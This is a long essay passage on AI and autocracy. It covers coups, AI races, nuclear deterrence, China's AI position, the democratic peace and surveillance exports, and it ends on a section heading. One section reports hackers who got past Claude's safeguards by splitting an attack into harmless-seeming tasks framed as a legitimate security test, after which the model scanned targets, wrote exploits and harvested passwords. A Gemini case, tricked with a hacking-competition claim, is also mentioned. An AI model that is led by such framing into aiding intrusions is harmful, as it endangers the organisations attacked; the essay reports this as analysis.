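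Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing their forces, for example between an army, a presidential guard and several intelligence services. They could do the same with AI by buying systems from competing suppliers and requiring several people to approve an attack, but each of these safeguards would make them depend on other people's cooperation again. Amodei worries that too few "fingers on the button" will be left to restrain a leader, but a leader with sole control would also have to protect a single point of failure.

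A ruler could be in particular danger while he is replacing soldiers with machines. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'État*, found that dividing the security forces makes coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new armed force raises the chance of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers can see that the new force weakens them, so they have a reason to act before it is ready. Generals who saw a ruler building an army of drones would have at least as strong a reason. A cautious ruler might introduce the machines slowly, as aids to existing units, until the officers no longer had the means to resist.

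### Weak AI and rival autocracies

Much of this assumes very capable AI. Patel doubts that staying in power takes much intelligence, and imagines a North Korea whose AI is far worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep the regime in place. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a famine and two successions, with informants, closed borders and prison camps. A modest model could also read the messages of the few thousand officials and officers who might organise a coup, which would take far less computing power than monitoring the whole nation.

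Patel's point is persuasive for surveillance and censorship. It applies less to soldiers and workers, because a weak model cannot run an army or do all the work in an economy. North Korea would still need people to grow food and guard the border. But if preventing a coup requires only a fixed level of AI capability, a ruler who reaches that level keeps the benefit however far ahead others get.

In the same conversation, Amodei says AI might weaken autocracies from within. He imagines giving everyone in an authoritarian country a personal AI that defends them against surveillance and that the government could not ban without losing power. He admits that people once had similar hopes for the internet and social media, and says only that it is worth another try. The Chinese government controls which chatbots its citizens can easily use, which suggests it would not readily allow such a tool.

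If autocrats do get control of their own populations, most of the remaining danger to them comes from abroad. That danger might shrink too if the standoff Amodei fears came about, which he compares to the rival autocratic spheres of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People living in those spheres could not expect a foreign army to free them, and would have no freer countries to look to.

In the worked example, a standoff that also cut the risk from outside by 90% would lower the total risk to 0.3% a year and raise the regime's half-life to about 231 years, giving it a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years. But a standoff between armed rivals could create new risks. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push each government to hand more of its defence and economy to AI, because governments that rely on people will fall behind. A ruler might knowingly give AI more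 power than he could safely supervise because he feared what his neighbours could do with theirs.

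## Whether autocracies with advanced AI threaten other countries

If a ruler gives AI control of his army because he fears his neighbours, they have reason to see him as a threat. But evidence that AI helps him at home doesn't show that he would use it against other countries. To conclude that, one must also assume that a government that represses its own people would attack or coerce other countries if AI made it strong enough.

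Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard). This argument is mostly about what those projects would be able to do. On intentions, Amodei relies largely on the CCP's history of repression, which is evidence about how it treats its own subjects.

### How a lead in AI could become dominance

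AI research is the first step toward dominance. In the same essay, Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors. Whoever has the best model can therefore use it to help build the next one, which gives them an advantage over developers with weaker models.

The leader's advantage could grow even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months to build, each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before, and the follower is always six months behind. At month 6, the leader has finished one generation and the follower none. By month 24, the leader has finished seven and the follower four. If every generation took six months, the leader would still be only one generation ahead.

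Taken literally, the example would produce infinitely many generations by month 30, so something has to slow the process down, perhaps a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be sped up. The follower can also catch up by copying the leader. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says Chinese developers have stayed close partly by training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic still expects a lead to last if the leader also has more computing power, because that allows more experiments and so leads to better methods.

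Anthropic thinks a government could put a new capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drones, into military use within weeks. It also expects the country leading in AI to move ahead in chips, biotechnology and materials. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes an industrial route to military advantage, in which robots do all the work, robot factories build more factories, and the economy grows by tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, while a rival growing at 3% would be about a third larger. The leading country could then build billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors.

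One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories and vehicles, so it matters which capabilities a lead is in. Bauschard wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify those capabilities and to say whether the advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether the leading country could deploy it at scale. As an example of a lead that would matter, he describes a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

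These questions distinguish a fast route to power from a slow one. An attacker can copy a program that finds software flaws onto thousands of computers in a day, so even a lead of a few months might be enough to do serious damage. Building millions of drones takes minerals, factories and fuel, so a rival would probably see them coming and have years to respond. In his interview with Patel, Amodei gives "offensive cyber dominance" as an example of a critical moment when one country might gain a large advantage, though he doesn't know whether there will be one such moment or several.

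### Whether nuclear weapons and other defences would hold

A country facing conquest by drones could threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Amodei is not confident that this would deter an attacker with powerful AI, which might find and destroy missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. The attacker might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when nuclear retaliation would make sense. Or it might attack despite the threat, since a government might be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm.

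Eliminating a nuclear arsenal is difficult because the attacker has to destroy almost all of it. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Few governments would accept a 40% chance of losing several cities. To reduce that risk below 1%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each submarine.

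The chances may not be independent, however. If AI discovered a new way to detect submarines, the method might work on all ten or on none. The attacker would have to trust a method it could not fully test without starting the war. Submarine crews might also change how they operate once they suspected someone could find them.

Governments' beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual capabilities. Geist and Lohn warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that a state might act dangerously if it only feared that AI had made its weapons vulnerable, for example by spreading them more widely or preparing to fire them sooner. Amodei likewise notes that differing views of how well deterrence works could make a nuclear standoff less stable. His worry about deterrence is therefore reasonable even if AI never becomes able to find submarines, but the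 danger would then be accidental war more than Chinese conquest.

Defences against drones, hacking and propaganda will also improve, but Amodei argues that they will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI, so a country with a runaway lead would prevail. He thinks attack and defence may be inherently fairly evenly matched in cyberspace, but that the side with much better AI would still win.

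There is some evidence that it matters who gets a capability first. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. According to the company, the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

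But a defender doesn't always need to match the attacker's AI. Without advanced AI, it can still disconnect a power station's controls from the internet, keep paper records or station troops on an island. Amodei's reply seems right about contests between AI systems, but it is less convincing about whole countries, which can make themselves hard to conquer in many other ways.

### Where Chinese AI stands

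The argument about Chinese domination depends on China being able to take the lead, and so far the United States is ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain.

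Anthropic's models were still ahead in late September. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other leading Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The weights of all three Chinese models are publicly available. The gap of about 12 points can't be converted directly into a lead in months, and Chinese developers may have better unreleased models.

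The gap in computing power is much larger. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover only the two companies. Counting chips from Google and Amazon would widen the gap, while counting the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers buy, rent abroad or obtain illegally would narrow it. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions on chips. Anthropic favours those restrictions, so it has an interest in how people read the numbers.

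China's strengths include talented researchers and abundant cheap energy. Anthropic thinks the CCP could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely in the economy and the security services. The company says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

These measures suggest that China is close enough to threaten others with AI but not on course to overpower the United States. If a runaway lead is possible, the United States is currently more likely to get one. A Chinese lead would require a change such as a large increase in China's chip supply, a breakthrough that reduced its need for chips, or a long American slowdown. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (October 2026), Vagle rejected even the argument that a slower American pace would let China win, calling it a misreading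 of Beijing's capabilities.

### Whether autocratic means aggressive

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, is the most direct challenge to the premise that autocracies with advanced AI threaten other countries. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression. The article argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that other countries should instead ask whether the country is aggressive, meaning whether it poses threats beyond its borders.

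By that test, Current Affairs considers the United States more dangerous than China. It cites the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the overthrow of foreign governments and, more recently, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland by force. It says China has done nothing remotely comparable and calls China the more rational and trustworthy of the two.

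The logical point is correct. Repression alone is weak evidence of plans for conquest, so Amodei would need evidence about foreign policy, and he offers little.

It is harder to show that China can be trusted with overwhelming power. Its restraint since it invaded Vietnam in 1979 may reflect peaceful aims, but it also had strong reasons to avoid a war with the United States. A lead in AI might remove those reasons. China also claims Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people, and a 2005 Chinese law authorises force if peaceful unification becomes impossible. The claim and the law are much better evidence of a threat than China's form of government, but they support a fear of war over Taiwan, not of world conquest.

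The same doubt applies to the United States, whose behavior under earlier balances of power may not predict what it would do with sole control of powerful AI. Amodei told Patel that a leading democracy should not simply announce that it was in charge, and that he wanted liberal democracies to negotiate what came next from a strong position. Other governments would have to trust the leading democracy to negotiate with them.

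### What research on war finds

The best-known finding on whether a country's regime type predicts its wars is that established democracies hardly ever fight one another, a pattern called the democratic peace. Critics have suggested that something else, such as trade or American power, explains the pattern. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) calculated that such a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain the association away. This makes it unlikely that the pattern is due to chance or a minor omitted factor, though it doesn't identify which feature of democracy keeps the peace.

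Democracies do fight autocracies. Doyle argued in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983) that the principles that lead liberal states to trust one another also lead them to distrust other states, and sometimes to attack them. Researchers still disagree about whether democracies are more peaceful overall. Rousseau, Gelpi and colleagues found evidence in *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace* (1996) that democracies were less likely to start international crises with any kind of state. Once a crisis had begun, however, they were less likely to use force first mainly when the opponent was another democracy.

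The world would therefore probably be safer if the leading AI powers were all democracies than if some were autocracies. But the research does not show that the autocracy is always the aggressor when a democracy and an autocracy fight. It also doesn't cover cases where one state is so strong that it has nothing to fear from war.

Autocracies also differ greatly in how often they start military conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) found that civilian regimes in which party colleagues can remove the dictator start conflicts no more often overall than democracies. Those colleagues tend to be wary of war. Military juntas are more willing to use force. Personalist dictators are also more belligerent, partly because nobody can restrain them and partly because the ruthless people who reach such positions tend to favour force.

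For decades after Mao's death, the CCP resembled the civilian regimes that Weeks found to be relatively restrained. Xi Jinping has since abolished the presidency's term limits and purged many senior generals, which brings China closer to personalist rule. If Weeks's explanation is right, this shift matters more for China's neighbours than the fact that China is an autocracy, as it also was under Xi's predecessors.

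AI could then link repression at home to danger abroad in a way Amodei's argument omits. A ruler who used AI to stop depending on colleagues and officers would also lose the people most able to talk him out of a war. He might become harder to overthrow and more likely to attack, even if his country had gained no lead over other countries.

Automating warfare could also weaken restraints in democracies. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to agree to one. A government that could fight with drones would need fewer sacrifices from its citizens and might find it easier to start a war against an autocracy. Nobody yet has the data to say how much of the democratic peace would survive that change.

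### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up at war even if neither wants to conquer the other. When one builds weapons to protect itself, the other cannot be sure they are only for defence, so it builds more of its own, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained that it is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI may well meet both conditions, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's.

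A simple game shows why mistrust can be enough to start a race. The table gives each outcome's value to one country, on an invented scale.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both to hold back, but a country that holds back alone does worst. If *p* is the chance that the other country will hold back, then holding back is worthwhile only if

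4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be greater than two-thirds. If falling behind would be catastrophic, say −10 instead of 0, *p* must be greater than 92%. Warnings that the loser of an AI race will be at the winner's mercy therefore make a race more likely, whether or not they are true.

The result changes if a country would rather win than have both sides hold back. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the country would race whatever it expected the other to do, and no reassurance would change that. Amodei and Current Affairs disagree partly about whether China has this preference. A government's regime type is some evidence of what it prefers, but its statements and past conduct are probably better evidence.

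Current Affairs complains that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma. He has called for an "entente" of democracies that gets powerful AI first. The magazine associates the word with the alliances that drew all the great powers into the First World War, which began as a local conflict. Bauschard argues that if Beijing believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might act while it still could. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort.

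Anthropic expects a large lead to have the opposite effect. It argues that developers and governments in a close race will be tempted to skip safety precautions, and that China will be more willing to discuss AI safety if the United States is well ahead. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both predictions could be right at different times. China might accept a lead once it was secure, but the years when the United States was building it could be unusually dangerous.

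Exaggerated fears make the dilemma worse. Vagle's title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 American intelligence had established that it wasn't. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, critics say that AI companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told American senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. The motives of those who give these warnings are a reason to ask for the evidence behind each claim, though they don't determine whether the danger is real.

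### Selling surveillance to other governments

An autocracy can harm people abroad by helping other governments repress their citizens. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled records of 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. They started with the sources for a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, then searched company websites and news reports, and had research assistants check every deal. The sales came from 36 countries and went to 136.

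China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. To study the buyers, the economists divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies. The table gives the average number of deals per buying country.

| Buyers in Beraja and colleagues | Deals from China | Deals from the United States |
|---|---|---|
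| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

About half of China's surveillance AI sales went to mature democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer and to import less advanced technology. Beraja and colleagues allowed for this by comparing surveillance AI with China's other high-technology exports. On that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. They found no such bias in American sales of surveillance AI or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

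Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest, which suggests that the unrest prompted the purchases. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Elections in the buying countries tended to get worse in the same years, for example because the government harassed the opposition or controlled the media.

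This is good evidence that governments under pressure want the technology, but weaker evidence that it keeps them in power. A ruler who is already dismantling elections may buy cameras as part of that effort, but could have done it without them. The economists also relied on announced deals, and could see prices for only about 5% of them. In case American companies were hiding sales to autocracies, the economists left the United States out of some comparisons, and the results hardly changed.

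Chinese companies also have a commercial motive for these exports, so the exports don't show that China wants to convert other countries to its form of government. Police contracts at home had made Chinese facial-recognition companies more likely to export. Still, citizens of the buying countries may suffer whatever the seller's motive. If the technology does help rulers stay in power, China could make autocracy more durable abroad without using military force.

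### Exiles and espionage

The connection between repression at home and harm abroad is clearest in the treatment of exiles. A government that fears its opponents has a reason to pursue them after they leave. Freedom House counted 1,219 direct acts against exiles by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, including physical attacks, abductions and unlawful deportations, and attributed about a fifth of them to China. Governments targeted exiles long before they had AI, which mainly makes it easier to monitor and harass them from a distance.

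In February 2026, for example, OpenAI linked Chinese law enforcement to operations meant to silence critics abroad. According to OpenAI, one of its users wrote reports describing operators who posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States, and who forged court documents to get a dissident's social media account removed. AI can help produce such messages in good English. The user may have exaggerated some of this to impress his superiors. Even so, regime type helps explain the threat here, because a government that tolerated criticism at home would have much less reason to silence it in another country.

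Hacking is a more general danger. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers divided the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing a legitimate test for a security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

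Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers still had to check its results. Some security researchers questioned how autonomous the operation was, because people had already automated many of these steps with ordinary tools.

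Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible, but it did not release the internet addresses, code samples or other traces that outside investigators normally use to compare an attack with the work of known groups. The choice of targets fits state espionage, and Anthropic could see account records that outsiders could not. Its conclusion may well be right, but readers have to rely on the judgement of a company that campaigns for a tougher policy towards China.

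Google provides some independent support for the broader claim that state-linked hackers use commercial AI. In the same month, its Threat Intelligence Group reported that a hacker it linked to China had got help from Google's Gemini model by claiming to be in a hacking competition. Google also made the attribution itself, but it observed different activity on a different system.

Espionage is poor evidence that autocracies are unusually aggressive, because democracies also spy on foreign governments and companies. The hacking campaign Anthropic described is better evidence that AI lets a small team attack many organisations at once. It also complicates the argument about which country leads in AI. The hackers could use an American model that Anthropic sells to the public, so they did not need China to have the best AI.

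## Whether the concern is a form of government or a nation

People who warn about "China" and AI can mean at least three things. They may mean the Chinese nation, about 1.4 billion people, whoever governs them. They may mean the present government under Xi and the CCP. Or they may mean autocracy, which China shares with dozens of other countries. A claim can be true of one of these and false of another. For example, Chinese intelligence agencies steal American research, but that isn't evidence that a chemistry student from Shanghai does.

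The United States has confused China's government with its people before. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of university scientists, many of them of Chinese descent, with hiding links to Chinese institutions. Several of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said it had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors treated people with ties to China differently.

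Amodei tries to distinguish China's government from the nation. He writes that he is not singling out China "out of animus to them in particular", and in his interview with Patel he said "this is about the government" and not about the people. He would sell authoritarian countries the medicines that AI discovers, though not chips or data centres. But in a passing remark he also told Patel that companies should build data centres in Africa "as long as they're not owned by China". Here he named the nation without distinguishing the CCP from a private Chinese company, and he set no condition about how the African country was governed.

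### Who worries Amodei most

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks the groups that might use AI to seize or keep power. He considers how much access each has to AI, how much political power it starts with, and whether it has a history of repression.

He puts the CCP first because it scores high on all three. China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. Its government already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, and exports the technology to other autocracies.

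Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. Amodei wants them to have AI weapons and strategic advice because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but they could turn these tools on their own citizens. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. American safeguards against such abuse include the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for policing. Amodei fears a government could get around such safeguards because AI tools need so few people to run them, and he says some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

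Other non-democratic countries with large data centres rank third. They can run advanced AI but have no companies that develop it. Most are less repressive than China, and the exceptions, such as North Korea, have no significant AI industry. The danger is that one of these governments might seize a data centre and use its AI for the government's own purposes.

Amodei puts AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward for him to write. They have the models, the computers and the expertise, and some have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users, whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least suspicious.

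Regime type alone can't explain this order, since it would put every autocracy above every democracy. Amodei is in effect considering both how much a government could do with AI and how little would restrain it. This is a sensible way to judge danger, and it gives him a reason other than dislike of the Chinese to worry more about China than about Saudi Arabia. It also means that the ranking should change if a government's AI capabilities or the restraints on it change.

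### If China became democratic, or the United States autocratic

One way to tell whether someone fears a regime or a nation is to imagine the same nation under a different regime. If China became a stable democracy, by Amodei's criteria it would belong in his second group, with the United States. He would have much less reason to worry, but some would remain because the new government would inherit the cameras and police databases.

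A rival's becoming a democracy would matter less to people who think mainly in terms of great-power rivalry. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and an American ally, but its success in computer chips still alarmed Washington. In 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in a dispute over chips. Americans mostly feared losing industries, though, and few expected Japan to use its chips to conquer them. Japan's being a democracy probably made the rivalry less frightening.

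If the United States became an autocracy, it would have the best models, far more computing power than anyone else and the world's strongest military. On Amodei's criteria, it would replace the CCP at the top of the list. Anyone who would still worry more about China is concerned with a nation, or with their own country's position, rather than with autocracy.

The possibility deserves some weight, given how far V-Dem's measures of restraint on the American president have fallen. Let *L* be the chance that China takes a decisive lead in AI and 1 − *L* the chance that the United States does. Let *c* be the chance that China is an autocracy if it leads, and *u* the chance that the United States is one if it leads. Then

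chance of an autocratic leader = *L* × *c* + (1 − *L*) × *u*.

With invented values of 10% for *L*, 95% for *c* and 5% for *u*, the total is 14%, of which China accounts for 9.5 points and the United States for 4.5. A policy that halved China's chance of leading would reduce the total to 9.5%. But if that policy relied on secrecy, emergency powers and close presidential control of AI companies, and so doubled the chance of an American autocracy to 10%, the total would be 14.25%, slightly more than at the start. Someone whose concern is autocracy therefore has to consider how winning the race would affect the winner's own government.

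### Whether policy treats other autocracies alike

The Gulf monarchies are a useful test because they are rich, undemocratic and friendly with the United States. V-Dem classifies Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as closed autocracies, as it does China.

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building the campus, and OpenAI is a partner in the first phase. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security requirements.

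An earlier American policy didn't follow regime type either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close partners easy access to advanced chips, shut out China and other countries under arms embargoes, and set limits for everyone else. Poland, Israel and Switzerland faced limits, as did Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

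Amodei thinks data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with the CCP, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large. But he advises caution about very large ones where the rule of law is weak. A 5-gigawatt campus would be very large by current standards, so by his reasoning the Abu Dhabi project needs more caution than an ordinary foreign data centre. The Gulf states' low place in his ranking depends on their limited AI capabilities, which projects like this one increase.

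In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He distinguished a purely financial stake from large data centres, which could give an authoritarian government military power or leverage over democracies. The distinction is reasonable, but even an investor without votes can have influence if the company may want more of its money. The Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

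In the same week, Anthropic broadened its existing ban on sales in certain places, including China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, could no longer buy access to Claude. Anthropic explained that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

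A Chinese citizen who founds a company in Canada can still be a customer, so the rule doesn't target Chinese people. But it isn't about autocracy in general either, since Anthropic's list of supported countries includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, whose governments could also put pressure on companies. A rule based on regime type would have to exclude these countries, unless there were some reason their governments' power over companies mattered less.

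A government that is sincerely concerned about autocracy might still reasonably treat a small, friendly autocracy differently from a large, hostile one. But its policy then depends in large part on the other country's hostility and capability, and officials who describe the policy as a defence of democracy are giving only part of the reason for it.

### Whether autocracy is acceptable once powerful AI exists

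If AI makes autocracy much worse and much harder to end, a friendly autocracy might be as unacceptable as a hostile one. In the essay, Amodei describes an "even stronger version" of his position, in which powerful AI makes the possibilities of totalitarianism so dark that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept". He compares autocracy to feudalism, which he says became unworkable with the industrial revolution.

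In their February 2026 interview, Patel said this sounded like a claim that the CCP cannot exist once such AI arrives. To him, it seemed to imply that the leading company or country would get to decide which kinds of government were allowed. Amodei replied that he was exploring the view and "not necessarily endorsing" it. He holds a weaker view, that democracies should worry a lot about authoritarian governments and try to limit their power. He agreed that a commitment to overthrow every such government might be impossible to carry out, and would lead those governments to take destabilising steps now. But he did not rule out intervention, which he said might turn out to be right or too extreme.

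The essay partly supports his account, because he introduces the idea as a position someone could hold. But he gives no objections to it there, so Patel had good reason to ask.

"Accept" is ambiguous, which is part of the difficulty. It could mean that everyone should condemn autocracy more strongly, which many people could agree with. It could also be a prediction that people living under autocracies will refuse to put up with them. Amodei told Patel that he hopes dictatorships will become "morally obsolete", and that fear of something worse will make people work harder to prevent them. Or it could mean that other countries would be justified in removing autocratic governments by force. Someone can hold the first view and reject the last, since a war to free people from a government armed with powerful AI might kill more of them than the government would.

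The comparison with feudalism only weakly supports any of these. Patel pointed out that if technology can make a form of government obsolete, democracy might be next, and Amodei agreed that it could go either way. Industrialisation also gave Stalin the railways, factories and radio he needed to run a totalitarian state. And if governments come to need their citizens less, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, AI may weaken one of the pressures that helped produce democracy.

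Patel also defended engagement with autocracies, arguing that the West was right to trade with China from the 1970s and 1980s because it made a great many people better off, and a poorer China might have been just as authoritarian, like North Korea. Amodei answered that AI will make growth easy, but political freedom and the fair distribution of wealth will be hard to achieve, so policy should concentrate on those. His argument holds only if growth does come easily to people whose country cannot buy the chips.

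### Judging practices instead of regimes

Governments could avoid deciding which regimes are acceptable by judging what each regime does. In *What Authoritarianism Is … and Is Not* (2018), the political scientist Marlies Glasius argued that researchers should study authoritarian practices, which she defined as patterns of action that undermine accountability to the people under someone's control. Her main examples are secrecy, disinformation and silencing critics. Elected governments and companies can also engage in these practices, and many things a dictatorship can do, such as vaccinating children, are not authoritarian.

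Amodei partly takes this approach. He rejects mass surveillance and mass propaganda in every country, and suggests that some large-scale uses of AI for these purposes should count as crimes against humanity, a standard that would apply equally in Beijing, Washington and Riyadh.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines whether AI systems enable such practices in different ways under different regimes. It covers six systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, in countries chosen to differ politically according to V-Dem and Freedom House. For each system, there had to be credible evidence that it used AI and enough public information in English. The paper traces each one through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state.

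| System | Where and for what | Regime class used in the study | Current state according to Sania and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading licence plates | Liberal democracy | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Electoral democracy | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Liberal democracy | Dismantled |
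| Lavender | Gaza, selecting targets for the Israeli military | Electoral democracy | Reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, policing | Closed autocracy | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow, metro payments and policing | Electoral autocracy | Expanding |

The American classification predates V-Dem's downgrade of the country. The researchers looked for features of each system that contributed to any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule:

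- **Coercive capacity** is the executive's monopoly on force and other kinds of compulsion. Lavender recommended people as military targets despite a reported error rate of 10%.
- **Accountability erosion** means removing or weakening oversight. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its restrictions.
- **Symbolic safeguards** are checks that exist but do not constrain anyone. The Israeli military said that analysts verified Lavender's targets, but investigative reporters found that they spent about 20 seconds checking whether a target was male.
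- **Information control** includes invasive surveillance as well as manipulation of what people can learn. IJOP draws on medical and utility records and even a database of second-hand cars.
- **Anticipatory repression** is coercion before anyone has acted. Moscow residents who had joined past protests reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest was yet planned.
- **Boundary control** means drawing political or social lines that exclude certain groups. In tests, SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag welfare applications from people who were not Dutch citizens.

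Sania and colleagues expected the enabling features to vary greatly between regimes, but found no clear pattern. Broad data-sharing, gaps in regulation and users who ignored the rules appeared in both democracies and autocracies.

They also found that a system can be dangerous without central control. IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six, so few people can block what the authorities do with them. Flock's network, which covers more than 6,000 American cities, is the most fragmented. Its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police departments, and the customers own the data. Private owners get no legal or ethical training, and informal sharing with the police can give federal agencies a way around state laws. Police have to record why they search the data, but many give vague reasons, and Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. It is unclear who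 is responsible when something goes wrong, and nobody has the authority to shut down the whole network.

This is a real problem that a focus on dictators would miss. But the study is weak evidence that regime type makes little difference. Sania and colleagues chose kinds of systems they already associated with authoritarianism and looked only for features that enable it. They left features that might prevent it to later research, so the study shows little about what those are. They also acknowledge that six systems with such different purposes can't support a general comparison.

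Some of their own findings suggest that regime type matters. The only system that officials are known to have dismantled was in a democracy. Amsterdam ended SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits, citing data that showed it performed worse than the existing method. Outside evaluators examined the British vans, while information about oversight was scarcest for IJOP, Sfera and Lavender. However, the vans and the American cameras are still spreading, so criticism does not always lead to correction. The people whom Lavender selected could not vote in Israeli elections, and democratic institutions give a government much less reason to protect foreigners than to protect its own citizens.

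### Anthropic and the US Department of War

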